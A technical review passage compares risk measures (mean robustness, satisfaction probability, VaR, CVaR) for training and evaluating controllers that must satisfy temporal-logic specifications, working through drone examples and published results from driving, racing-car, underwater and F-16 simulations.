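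### A shortcut that can overstate CVaR

A popular alternative adds the current risk level to the state instead of the accumulated reward, which is attractive because a risk level always lies between 0 and 1. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) show in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this method can be suboptimal no matter how finely one divides that range.

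Suppose half of all days are calm, and the drone's margin on those days is 2 metres. On windy days it can take a steady route with a margin of 1 metre, or a risky route with an 80% chance of a 3-metre margin and a 20% chance of a −2-metre margin. The designer wants the highest CVaR at α = 0.5, which is the average margin over the worst half of days.

With the steady route, the worst half consists of all the windy days, so CVaR is 1. With the risky route, it consists of the failures (10 percent of all days) and enough calm days to make up the other 40 percent. CVaR is then (0.1 × (−2) + 0.4 × 2)/0.5 = 1.2, the highest value any policy can reach.

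The shortcut divides the worst half between windy and calm days. If a share ζ falls on windy days, the risk level there is also ζ in this example, and the average is

ζ · CVaR_ζ(windy days) + (1 − ζ) · 2

For a fixed route, the lowest value of this expression over all ζ is the correct CVaR. The error comes from choosing the better route separately for each ζ. The steady route is better below ζ = 0.5 and the risky one above it, so the lowest value becomes 1.5. No policy achieves this value, because ζ exists only in the calculation and a drone can't change its route based on it. At ζ = 0.5 the two routes tie, so the method may also return the steady route, which has the lower CVaR.

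In longer tasks, the risk level changes at every step. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives it as α multiplied by the factors the calculation has applied to the transition probabilities so far.

The shortcut swaps the order of a maximum over policies and a minimum over ζ, which can raise the result but never lower it. Hau and colleagues trace the mistake to a 2015 paper by Chow and others and find it in several later algorithms. The method still evaluates the CVaR of a given policy correctly. A similar decomposition finds the best policy for VaR. Methods that track accumulated reward are unaffected.

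### Putting a price on failure

A designer who limits how often the controller fails, and not how deeply, can avoid these difficulties by training with a multiplier. The multiplier λ turns the constraint on p into part of the score:

E[ρ] + λp

Each run scores ρ, plus λ if it succeeds, so any ordinary policy-gradient method can maximize the total. For the three drone policies, the scores are:

| Policy | Score | Best when |
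|---|---|---|
| A | 1.64 + 0.88λ | λ is below 13.4 |
| C | 0.568 + 0.96λ | λ is between 13.4 and about 17.6 |
| B | 0.039 + 0.99λ | λ is above about 17.6 |

At λ = 13.4 metres, one percentage point of satisfaction probability is worth 13.4 centimetres of mean robustness.

Training can find the multiplier automatically. After each update of the policy, the algorithm estimates p from recent runs and sets

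λ ← max(0, λ + η · (floor − p))

where η is a step size. If the policy fails too often, success becomes more valuable, and if it exceeds the floor, success becomes less valuable.

Suppose the floor is 0.95, η is 1, λ starts at zero, and the learner always finds the best policy for the current λ. It first chooses A, which falls short of the floor by 0.07, so λ rises by 0.07 per update. After about 190 updates, λ passes 13.4 and the learner switches to C. C exceeds the floor by 0.01, so λ slowly falls until the learner switches back to A. The learner then keeps alternating between the two, choosing A in about one update in eight. This matches the best random mix found earlier for that floor.

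If training stops on A, the final policy misses the floor. A designer who wants a single policy should save candidates during training and test each one. If no policy can meet the floor, λ grows without limit, which the designer can treat as a warning.

Training with a multiplier can also miss the best single policy. If C's mean were 0.45 instead of 0.568, C would still be the best choice for a floor of 0.95, but at every λ at least one of A and B would score higher. The learner would alternate between A and B and never produce C.

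Ikemoto and Ushio train deep neural networks with a multiplier. Their constraint counts violating steps, so the multiplier sets the penalty for each violating step rather than for each failed run.

*Worst-case Satisfaction of STL Specifications Using Feedforward Neural Network Controllers* also uses Lagrange multipliers in training, but it maximizes the minimum robustness over a set of starting conditions. This objective depends on the worst starting condition, however unlikely, and not on the probability of failure.

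### Risk measured only after training

In *Risk-Awareness in Learning Neural Controllers for Temporal Logic Objectives*, Hashemi, Qin and colleagues (2022) report that a plain multiplier method did not scale to their problems. It needs a multiplier for every starting state and model, and the objective has many local optima. They replace it with a rule that switches between satisfying an STL formula and improving performance.

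The designer first chooses a robustness margin, such as 0.3. At each training step, the algorithm calculates a smoothed robustness that never exceeds the true ρ, then compares it with the margin:

- If robustness is at or below the margin, the algorithm takes a step that improves performance, provided that this does not reduce robustness. Otherwise, it takes a step that raises robustness.
- If robustness is above the margin, it takes a smaller step to improve performance.

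Hashemi and colleagues use VaR and CVaR only to evaluate the finished controllers, not in this rule. They calculate both measures from a million simulated runs of each controller.

In one test, a simulated vehicle had to reach one of two regions within 10 steps, avoid a third region for 20 steps, and get close to a target quickly. Its starting position and heading were random, as was a model error of up to 1 percent. Converted to the convention used here, where higher is better, the results were:

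| α | VaR, margin 0.3 | CVaR, margin 0.3 | VaR, margin 0.5 | CVaR, margin 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.246 | 0.132 | 0.540 | 0.417 |
| 0.02 | 0.133 | 0.036 | 0.421 | 0.311 |
| 0.01 | 0.059 | −0.027 | 0.336 | 0.239 |
| 0.001 | −0.133 | −0.191 | 0.121 | 0.067 |

Training with a given robustness margin does not guarantee that margin in the worst runs. With a margin of 0.3, more than 5 percent of runs had a robustness below 0.3, and between 0.1 and 1 percent violated the formula. With a margin of 0.5, the average robustness of even the worst 0.1 percent of runs was positive, so fewer than one run in 1,000 violated the formula. The average performance score fell from 35.3 to 33.4.

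Mean robustness was 0.61 with the smaller margin and 0.85 with the larger one. A designer who saw only the mean of 0.61 would have little reason to suspect that the controller sometimes fails.

A quadrotor trained with a margin of only 0.1 had a CVaR of 0.284 at α = 0.001, better than either controller in the table. The chosen margin therefore predicts the tail only loosely. The quadrotor wasn't necessarily safer, because its predicates use a different scale.

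This suggests that a designer could control CVaR without its noisy gradient by training controllers with several margins, measuring each one's CVaR, and keeping the best-performing one that meets the requirement. Each vehicle controller took about 18 minutes to train, so trying ten margins would take about three hours. This search varies only the margin, though, and a method that trains directly on CVaR might find a better trade-off.

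### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning is meant to waste fewer runs by learning the whole distribution of returns from each state and action. A neural network typically predicts a set of quantiles, from which one can calculate VaR, CVaR or other measures. Successful runs then help train the predictions even when only the tail affects the choice of action.

Many such methods choose the action with the highest CVaR at every step. Moghimi and Ku (2026), in *Risk-sensitive actor-critic with static spectral risk measures*, point out that this does not necessarily maximize the CVaR of the whole run, because the worst 10 percent of outcomes from a later state are not the same as the worst 10 percent from the start.

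The method adds the accumulated reward and the current discount factor to the state, then alternates between two steps. For CVaR, these are improving the policy with the threshold c fixed and updating c using the learned distribution. The method also works for other spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of quantiles that give worse outcomes at least as much weight as better ones.

Moghimi and Ku report that the method consistently outperformed existing risk-sensitive methods, both when the agent could interact with its environment and when it learned from a fixed dataset. The tests included trading and simulated control tasks. In one task, the agent had a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step above a speed limit.

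Alternating between c and the policy may not remove the tail barrier. At α = 0.05, A's threshold is −1, and A has no shortfall below it. With c = −1, A is already as good as any other policy, so the policy step cannot improve on it and c stays at −1. Greenberg and colleagues likewise found that distributional methods have limitations similar to those of CVaR policy gradients.

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) addresses the low sample efficiency of CVaR policy gradients by also using gradients of quantiles (VaR). Unlike CVaR, VaR has a valid dynamic-programming decomposition, which the paper uses in an algorithm that tracks cumulative rewards.

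In recent work with STL, Tang and colleagues state their problem as maximizing expected robustness, with no separate measure of the tail. *Conformal Data-driven Control of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses a tail measure, CVaR, to design controllers for STL tasks, because the CVaR of a cost is an upper bound on its VaR and is easier to optimize.

| Work | Tail measure | Where it enters | Tested on |
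|---|---|---|---|
| Tamar and colleagues | CVaR | training | game scores |
| Greenberg and colleagues | CVaR | training | ordinary returns |
| Moghimi and Ku | CVaR and other spectral measures | training | ordinary returns |
| Hashemi and colleagues | VaR and CVaR | evaluation | STL robustness |
| Tang and colleagues | none | none | STL tasks |
| *Conformal Data-driven Control of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* | CVaR as a bound on VaR | controller design | STL tasks |

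The reinforcement learning methods in the table that train on CVaR have therefore shown their benefits only on ordinary returns. The policy-gradient versions should be the easiest to transfer to STL, because they need only one score per run and ρ can replace the return. Moghimi and Ku's method needs rewards that add up over time. The step rewards for "always" formulas add up to ρ, but only without discounting.

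## How do trained controllers rank under each measure?

A designer can use the same test runs to compare trained controllers under every measure, because each measure is computed from the robustness values of those runs, one value per run. However, some measures need far more runs than others to give a reliable ranking.

### How many runs each measure needs

Satisfaction probability is the easiest to estimate. Each run either succeeds or fails, so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that f is below 0.1 percent, the designer needs so many failure-free runs that a controller with f = 0.001 would produce them at most 5 percent of the time:

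0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

That takes 2,995 runs without a failure, or about 4,740 runs if one of them fails. A good controller can miss this standard by bad luck. One that fails once in 10,000 runs, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 2,995 runs. *SPoRt* (2025) uses a related result from the scenario approach to bound an existing policy's violation probability from N test runs.

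To bound VaR from below, the designer can sort the runs by robustness. With 100 flights, the fifth-lowest robustness is a lower bound on VaR at α = 0.10 with more than 95% confidence. It exceeds the true VaR only if at most four flights have robustness at or below the true VaR. Each flight has at least a 10% chance of landing in that range, so the probability that at most four do is no more than 2.4%.

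Lindemann and colleagues instead draw a confidence band around the whole distribution. With confidence 1 − η, the observed share of runs below any level is within

√(ln(2/η)/(2N))

of the true share. For 100 flights and 95% confidence this is 13.6 percentage points, so the band gives no lower bound at all for VaR at α = 0.10. Its advantage is that it holds for every risk level at once, which lets a designer look at several levels before choosing one.

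Bounding CVaR from sampled runs requires a limit on how bad a run can be, because any sample could miss a rare enough disaster. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses one bound that counts a small share of the runs as if they had the worst possible robustness. For N runs and 95% confidence, the share is √(ln 20/(2N)).

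Suppose 1,000 test flights of policy B include ten failures. The lower bound on CVaR then assigns a probability of 3.9 percent to the deepest possible incursion. If no flight can go more than 6 metres into the zone, the bound at α = 0.10 is −2.87 metres, compared with a true value of −0.51. If incursions could reach 20 metres, the same data would give a bound of −8.29 metres.

Hoeffding's inequality, the usual bound for the mean, requires ρ to have both a lower and an upper limit. When ρ has no natural limits, the designer can clip it. But clipping failures at a shallow depth discards the information about deep failures that is the main reason for using CVaR.

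### Four lane-keeping controllers

Lindemann and colleagues compared four neural networks that steer a car through a double left turn in CARLA, a driving simulator. A separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h. Two networks learned by imitating an expert controller. The other two used control barrier functions learned from expert demonstrations. These functions define a safe set of states for the controller to stay in. In each pair, one network received the car's full state. The second imitation network received only part of it, and the second barrier network estimated the car's position from camera images.

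Each controller drove 1,000 times, with random starting positions and headings and random noise on the steering. The first requirement was that the car always stay within 2.25 metres of its planned path. In the table, p is the observed success rate, and the other figures are the paper's lower bounds, intended to hold with 99% confidence and converted so that higher is better:

| Controller | p | Mean | VaR, α = 0.15 | VaR, α = 0.05 | CVaR, α = 0.15 |
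|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, full state | 0.975 | 0.248 | 0.168 | −0.462 | −1.436 |
| Barrier, full state | 0.863 | 0.375 | −0.135 | −1.125 | −1.818 |
| Barrier, camera | 0.364 | −0.357 | −0.580 | −1.250 | −2.420 |
| Imitation, partial state | 0.005 | −1.166 | −1.250 | −1.250 | −2.776 |

The barrier controller with full state has the highest mean robustness, but it failed on 13.7 percent of runs, compared with 2.5 percent for its imitation counterpart. Drone policies A and C show the same conflict between the two measures, but the barrier and imitation controllers were not designed to show it. Lindemann and colleagues prefer the imitation controller because of the barrier controller's long tail.

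The evidence is stronger for the ranking by VaR than for the ranking by mean. At α = 0.15, the imitation controller's VaR lies between 0.168 and 0.258 metres, above the barrier controller's range of −0.135 to 0.125, so the ranking by VaR is secure. The intervals for the means overlap (0.248 to 0.610 for the imitation controller and 0.375 to 0.736 for the barrier controller), so by the paper's bounds the barrier controller's higher mean could be due to chance.

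The lower bounds on CVaR are uninformative. Lindemann and colleagues clip ρ to between −1.25 and 2.25 metres, so CVaR can't be below −1.25, but all four bounds are lower than that. Each bound subtracts 1.53 metres for sampling error. Without that allowance, the estimates are 0.09, −0.29, −0.89 and −1.25, in the same order as the success rates. Reducing the allowance to 0.1 metres would take about 233,000 runs per controller, compared with about 3,200 for the mean. Lindemann and colleagues drop CVaR after this first requirement.

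The paper's formula also gives no finite bound for VaR at α = 0.05, because with 1,000 runs the confidence band is 5.1 percentage points wide on each side, which exceeds α. The reported figures are presumably close to the worst run in each sample. The worst run is a valid lower bound but a very pessimistic one, since roughly the 35th-worst run would also have given a valid bound.

The two controllers with partial information did worse than their full-state counterparts on all the other requirements too. For the full-state controllers, the results were:

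| Requirement | Controller | p | Mean | VaR, α = 0.15 | VaR, α = 0.10 | VaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2.25 m of the path after the first 10 s | Imitation | 0.975 | 0.254 | 0.168 | 0.078 | −0.462 |
| | Barrier | 1 | 0.810 | 0.944 | 0.924 | 0.794 |
| Within 1.25 m for 5 s, starting in the first 5 s | Imitation | 1 | 0.652 | 0.584 | 0.524 | 0.324 |
| | Barrier | 0.998 | 0.297 | 0.157 | 0.137 | −0.063 |
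| After 10 s, recover from any error above 1.25 m within 5 s | Imitation | 0.703 | −0.127 | −0.088 | −0.128 | −0.248 |
| | Barrier | 0.974 | −0.129 | 0.015 | 0.005 | −0.055 |
| Turn back towards the path within 2 s of such an error | Imitation | 1 | 0.517 | 0.580 | 0.540 | 0.130 |
| | Barrier | 1 | 0.553 | 0.470 | 0.440 | 0.320 |

The barrier controller never failed after the first 10 seconds, so its long tail comes from the start of the run, when it is still correcting its initial position. Every measure ranks the controllers the same way on the first two requirements in this table.

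On the third, the two controllers' means are practically equal, with the imitation controller ahead by 2 millimetres. But the imitation controller failed on 30 percent of runs, compared with 2.6 percent for the barrier controller. A designer who saw only the means would have no reason to choose one over the other.

On the last requirement, neither controller failed. The imitation controller has the better VaR at risk levels α = 0.15 and 0.10, but the barrier controller has the better VaR at 0.05. This reversal is less reliable than it looks, because the figures at 0.05 depend on about the worst run in 1,000. The formula also mixes metres with radians, so changing the units could change the ranking.

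### Changing the sensor or the simulator

Cleaveland and colleagues asked whether a controller that ranks well in one simulator still ranks well in a more realistic one. They used reinforcement learning to train six neural networks to steer a small racing car around a corner in a hallway. The reward included a large penalty for hitting a wall. The car senses the walls with a lidar that measures distances along 21 laser rays.

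Training used idealized lidar with a little noise. The tests added two harder versions. In one, five randomly chosen rays gave false readings for the whole run, as happens with reflective surfaces. In the other, a generative network trained on real sensor data produced the readings. Each controller drove 50,000 times with each version. The table gives VaR and CVaR at α = 0.10, again with higher values better:

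| Controller | VaR, ideal | VaR, missing rays | VaR, learned | CVaR, ideal | CVaR, missing rays | CVaR, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | −0.111 | −0.122 | 0.080 | −0.152 | −0.167 |
| 2 | 0.059 | −0.084 | −0.085 | 0.044 | −0.126 | −0.121 |
| 3 | 0.037 | −0.165 | −0.119 | 0.030 | −0.201 | −0.184 |
| 4 | 0.091 | −0.026 | −0.106 | 0.079 | −0.106 | −0.152 |
| 5 | 0.067 | −0.041 | −0.080 | 0.056 | −0.095 | −0.106 |
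| 6 | 0.050 | −0.030 | −0.055 | 0.044 | −0.078 | −0.103 |

With ideal lidar, VaR and CVaR ranked the six controllers in the same order, and all six looked safe. With either harder sensor, every controller violated the requirement on at least 8 percent of runs. With the learned lidar, controller 1 fell from first to last by VaR, and controller 6 rose from fifth to first. The ranking in the training environment was therefore little help in choosing a controller for the harder one.

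The test with missing rays was a much better guide to the ranking with the learned lidar, especially when measured by CVaR. Controller 4 ranks first with missing rays by VaR but third by CVaR, and it ranks fourth by both measures with the learned lidar. The CVaR rankings in the two tests are the same except that controllers 2 and 4 swap places. Six controllers are too few to establish that CVaR generally predicts better, but it makes sense that the worst runs in a mildly disturbed environment resemble ordinary runs in a badly disturbed one.

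The second test used an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline on the seabed. If it strays outside a certain range of distances from the pipe, it must return within a set time. Cleaveland and colleagues trained four controllers on a simplified model, each with a different safe range in its reward. They then tested each one 5,000 times on that model and 300 times in a detailed physics simulator:

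| Safe range setting | VaR, simple model | VaR, physics simulator | CVaR, simple model | CVaR, physics simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.12 | 7.94 | 7.03 | 4.37 |
| 15 | 1.89 | −5.08 | −2.31 | −13.12 |
| 30 | 8.29 | 6.03 | 5.27 | −8.78 |
| 50 | 10.07 | 8.40 | 7.37 | 5.49 |

The ranking is mostly the same in both simulators. By CVaR it is identical, and by VaR only the two best controllers switch places. In the physics simulator, the third-ranked controller, with setting 30, is acceptable by VaR, which is well above zero, but not by CVaR, which is far below zero.

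That contrast is uncertain because the sample is small. With 300 runs, the paper's CVaR bound would assign about 70 percent of the tail to the worst possible outcome, so −8.78 may mostly reflect the assumed limit or a few very bad runs. The paper's VaR formula gives no bound with so few runs, so the VaR figures for the physics simulator are probably estimates rather than bounds.

Neither test reports the mean or the satisfaction rate, so they can't show whether a designer using those measures would have picked different controllers.

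### Bounding the change in risk

Cleaveland and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse a controller can do in a new environment. Suppose that, under the same random draws, its trajectory there always stays within Δ of its trajectory in the old environment. Then ρ falls by at most Δ on every run, so its mean, VaR and CVaR also fall by at most Δ. If one controller leads another by at least 2Δ on one of these measures, the other can't overtake it in the new environment.

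A useful Δ is hard to find. A designer can calculate Δ from how strongly the dynamics, sensors and controller amplify small changes, but the result grows with every time step unless the system is stable enough to keep its trajectories close. In the racing tests, for every controller, the largest measured distance between a run with missing rays and the matching run with learned lidar was more than 2.5. With missing rays, the best and worst controllers differed by only 0.12 in CVaR, so the guarantee about rankings never applies.

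A second theorem treats the distance between trajectories as random and replaces Δ with the risk of that distance. CVaR can then fall by at most the average distance over the worst tenth of runs. For controller 6, this limit is 1.55, but CVaR fell by 0.025. Ranking the controllers by these bounds correctly puts 5 and 6 in the top two, but it puts controller 3 third, although that controller has the lowest CVaR with the learned lidar. Computing the bounds also requires matched runs in both environments, and a designer who has those can measure the new risk directly.

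The paper also wrongly applies this second theorem to VaR. The proof requires a subadditive measure, and VaR is not subadditive. Suppose a drone's robustness is −1 on 8 percent of flights and +1 otherwise, and a new environment lowers it by 2 on a different 8 percent. At α = 0.10, the original VaR is +1 and the VaR of the change is 0, so the theorem would imply a new VaR of at least +1. But 16 percent of flights now fail, so the true VaR is −1. The reported VaR bounds held in the experiments, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

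### Predicting robustness from past runs

Conformal prediction uses past runs to bound the robustness of the next one without assuming any particular distribution. Given 99 past runs, the next run's robustness is at least as high as the fifth-lowest with probability at least 0.95. This holds if all 100 runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, because the new run is then equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest.

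The 95 percent is an average over possible sets of past runs. *Conformal Data-driven Control of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* points out that the same coverage is not guaranteed for a particular set, where the true probability follows a beta distribution. With 99 past runs, there is a 5 percent chance of getting a set for which the next run has more than a 9 percent probability of falling below the bound, instead of 5 percent.

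A monitor can use the same idea during a run. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) predicts the rest of the trajectory, calculates its robustness, and subtracts an error margin based on comparing earlier predictions with what happened. It also allows for a distribution shift between the calibration runs and the runs being monitored. Such shifts are common because, as *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes, engineers often collect data under controlled conditions that differ from those in operation.

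*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) uses conformal prediction to filter a learned controller's actions. The controller sets the throttle of a simulated F-16 and must keep the airspeed within 5 percent of a target during the last 10 seconds of a 60-second run. The training reward covers tracking and smooth throttle use but not STL robustness.

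At each step of 0.1 seconds, the filter works as follows:

1. A linear model predicts the next airspeed for each throttle setting within reach.
2. The filter adds an error margin that covered 70 percent of the model's errors in calibration runs.
3. It repeats the prediction over six steps and finds the lowest robustness consistent with the margins.
4. It applies the least restrictive throttle setting that keeps this value positive, or the setting with the highest value if none does.

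Beirami and Islam compared the controller alone, the controller with a simple limit on how fast the throttle may change, and the controller with the conformal filter. They made the requirement and the flying conditions harder in stages, with 20 runs per case. Each cell gives the satisfaction rate and the mean robustness:

| Conditions | Controller alone | With throttle limit | With conformal filter |
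|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 100%, 0.044 | 100%, 0.044 | 100%, 0.044 |
| Mild | 100%, 0.030 | 100%, 0.032 | 100%, 0.032 |
| Moderate | 90%, 0.016 | 95%, 0.021 | 100%, 0.020 |
| Strong | 60%, 0.006 | 75%, 0.017 | 95%, 0.017 |

In the hardest case, the two filtered controllers have the same reported mean, 0.017, but satisfaction rates of 75 and 95 percent. These figures can't all be right, so they don't show that controllers with equal means can fail at different rates. The case requires the airspeed to stay within 2 percent of the target, so ρ can't exceed 0.02, and the mean at 75 percent satisfaction can be at most 0.015.

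The satisfaction rates alone are more informative, though each comes from only 20 runs. The conformal filter succeeded in 19 runs and the unfiltered controller in 12, a difference that is probably real. The throttle limit succeeded in 15, so the filter's lead over it could easily be due to chance. With 19 successes in 20 runs, the 95% lower confidence bound on the filter's satisfaction probability is only 0.78.

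The filter also has no guarantee in the hard cases. Beirami and Islam calibrated it on nominal flights of the unfiltered controller, so the calibration data doesn't match either the disturbed conditions or the filtered actions. Even in nominal flight, a 70 percent margin on one-step errors doesn't give 70 percent coverage over six steps. The simulation tracks only airspeed and engine power and holds the rest of the aircraft's state fixed. With the filter, the aircraft took 6.3 seconds to settle after a change of target speed, instead of 2.3.

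### Does training on the mean lower the satisfaction rate?

None of these controllers was trained to maximize mean robustness, satisfaction probability or CVaR. The CARLA networks learned from an expert, and the racing and underwater controllers were trained with hand-written rewards. The results show that the choice of measure can change which finished controller a designer selects, but they can't show what happens when the same learning algorithm optimizes each measure in turn. A low success rate here may come from the architecture, the sensors or the training data.

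A direct test would change only the objective, keeping the algorithm, memory and number of training runs the same. It would repeat the training several times for each objective and score every resulting controller under all the measures. The 2015 and 2016 grid experiments came closest, but they trained only one policy per objective, and maximizing their robustness rewards was not exactly the same as maximizing mean robustness.

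The earlier example of a robot between two targets shows that the problem can occur. In *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026) train with rewards that add up to a run's score, which is its final robustness minus penalties for safety violations. They prove that if the environment has no randomness and every starting state allows a positive score, any policy with the highest expected score satisfies the specification. This follows because the best score from each starting state is positive, and a violating run can't have a positive score. They note that this guarantee no longer holds with random dynamics.

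The recent experiments do not show that training on the mean lowers the satisfaction rate. The comparison by Bozkurt and colleagues, described earlier, varied the memory as well as the reward. *ROVER* (2025) reports average robustness and satisfaction rates for robot policies before and after retraining. Satisfaction rose from 30 to 83 percent, from 8 to 99 percent and from 87 to 95 percent, but the retraining responded to regulators' feedback based on several measures, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the mean.

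*Logic-VLA* (2026) comes closer to varying only the objective. It trains a robot model that turns camera images and spoken-style instructions into actions. One of its comparison methods directly maximizes a smoothed robustness. Doubling the weight on robustness raised the satisfaction rate slightly, from 76.2 to 78.8 percent, but cut success at the robot's task, which the formula does not cover, from 68.5 to 45.0 percent. Training instead on pairs of satisfying and violating runs gave the highest satisfaction rates, with task success at most 1.8 percentage points below the original model's.
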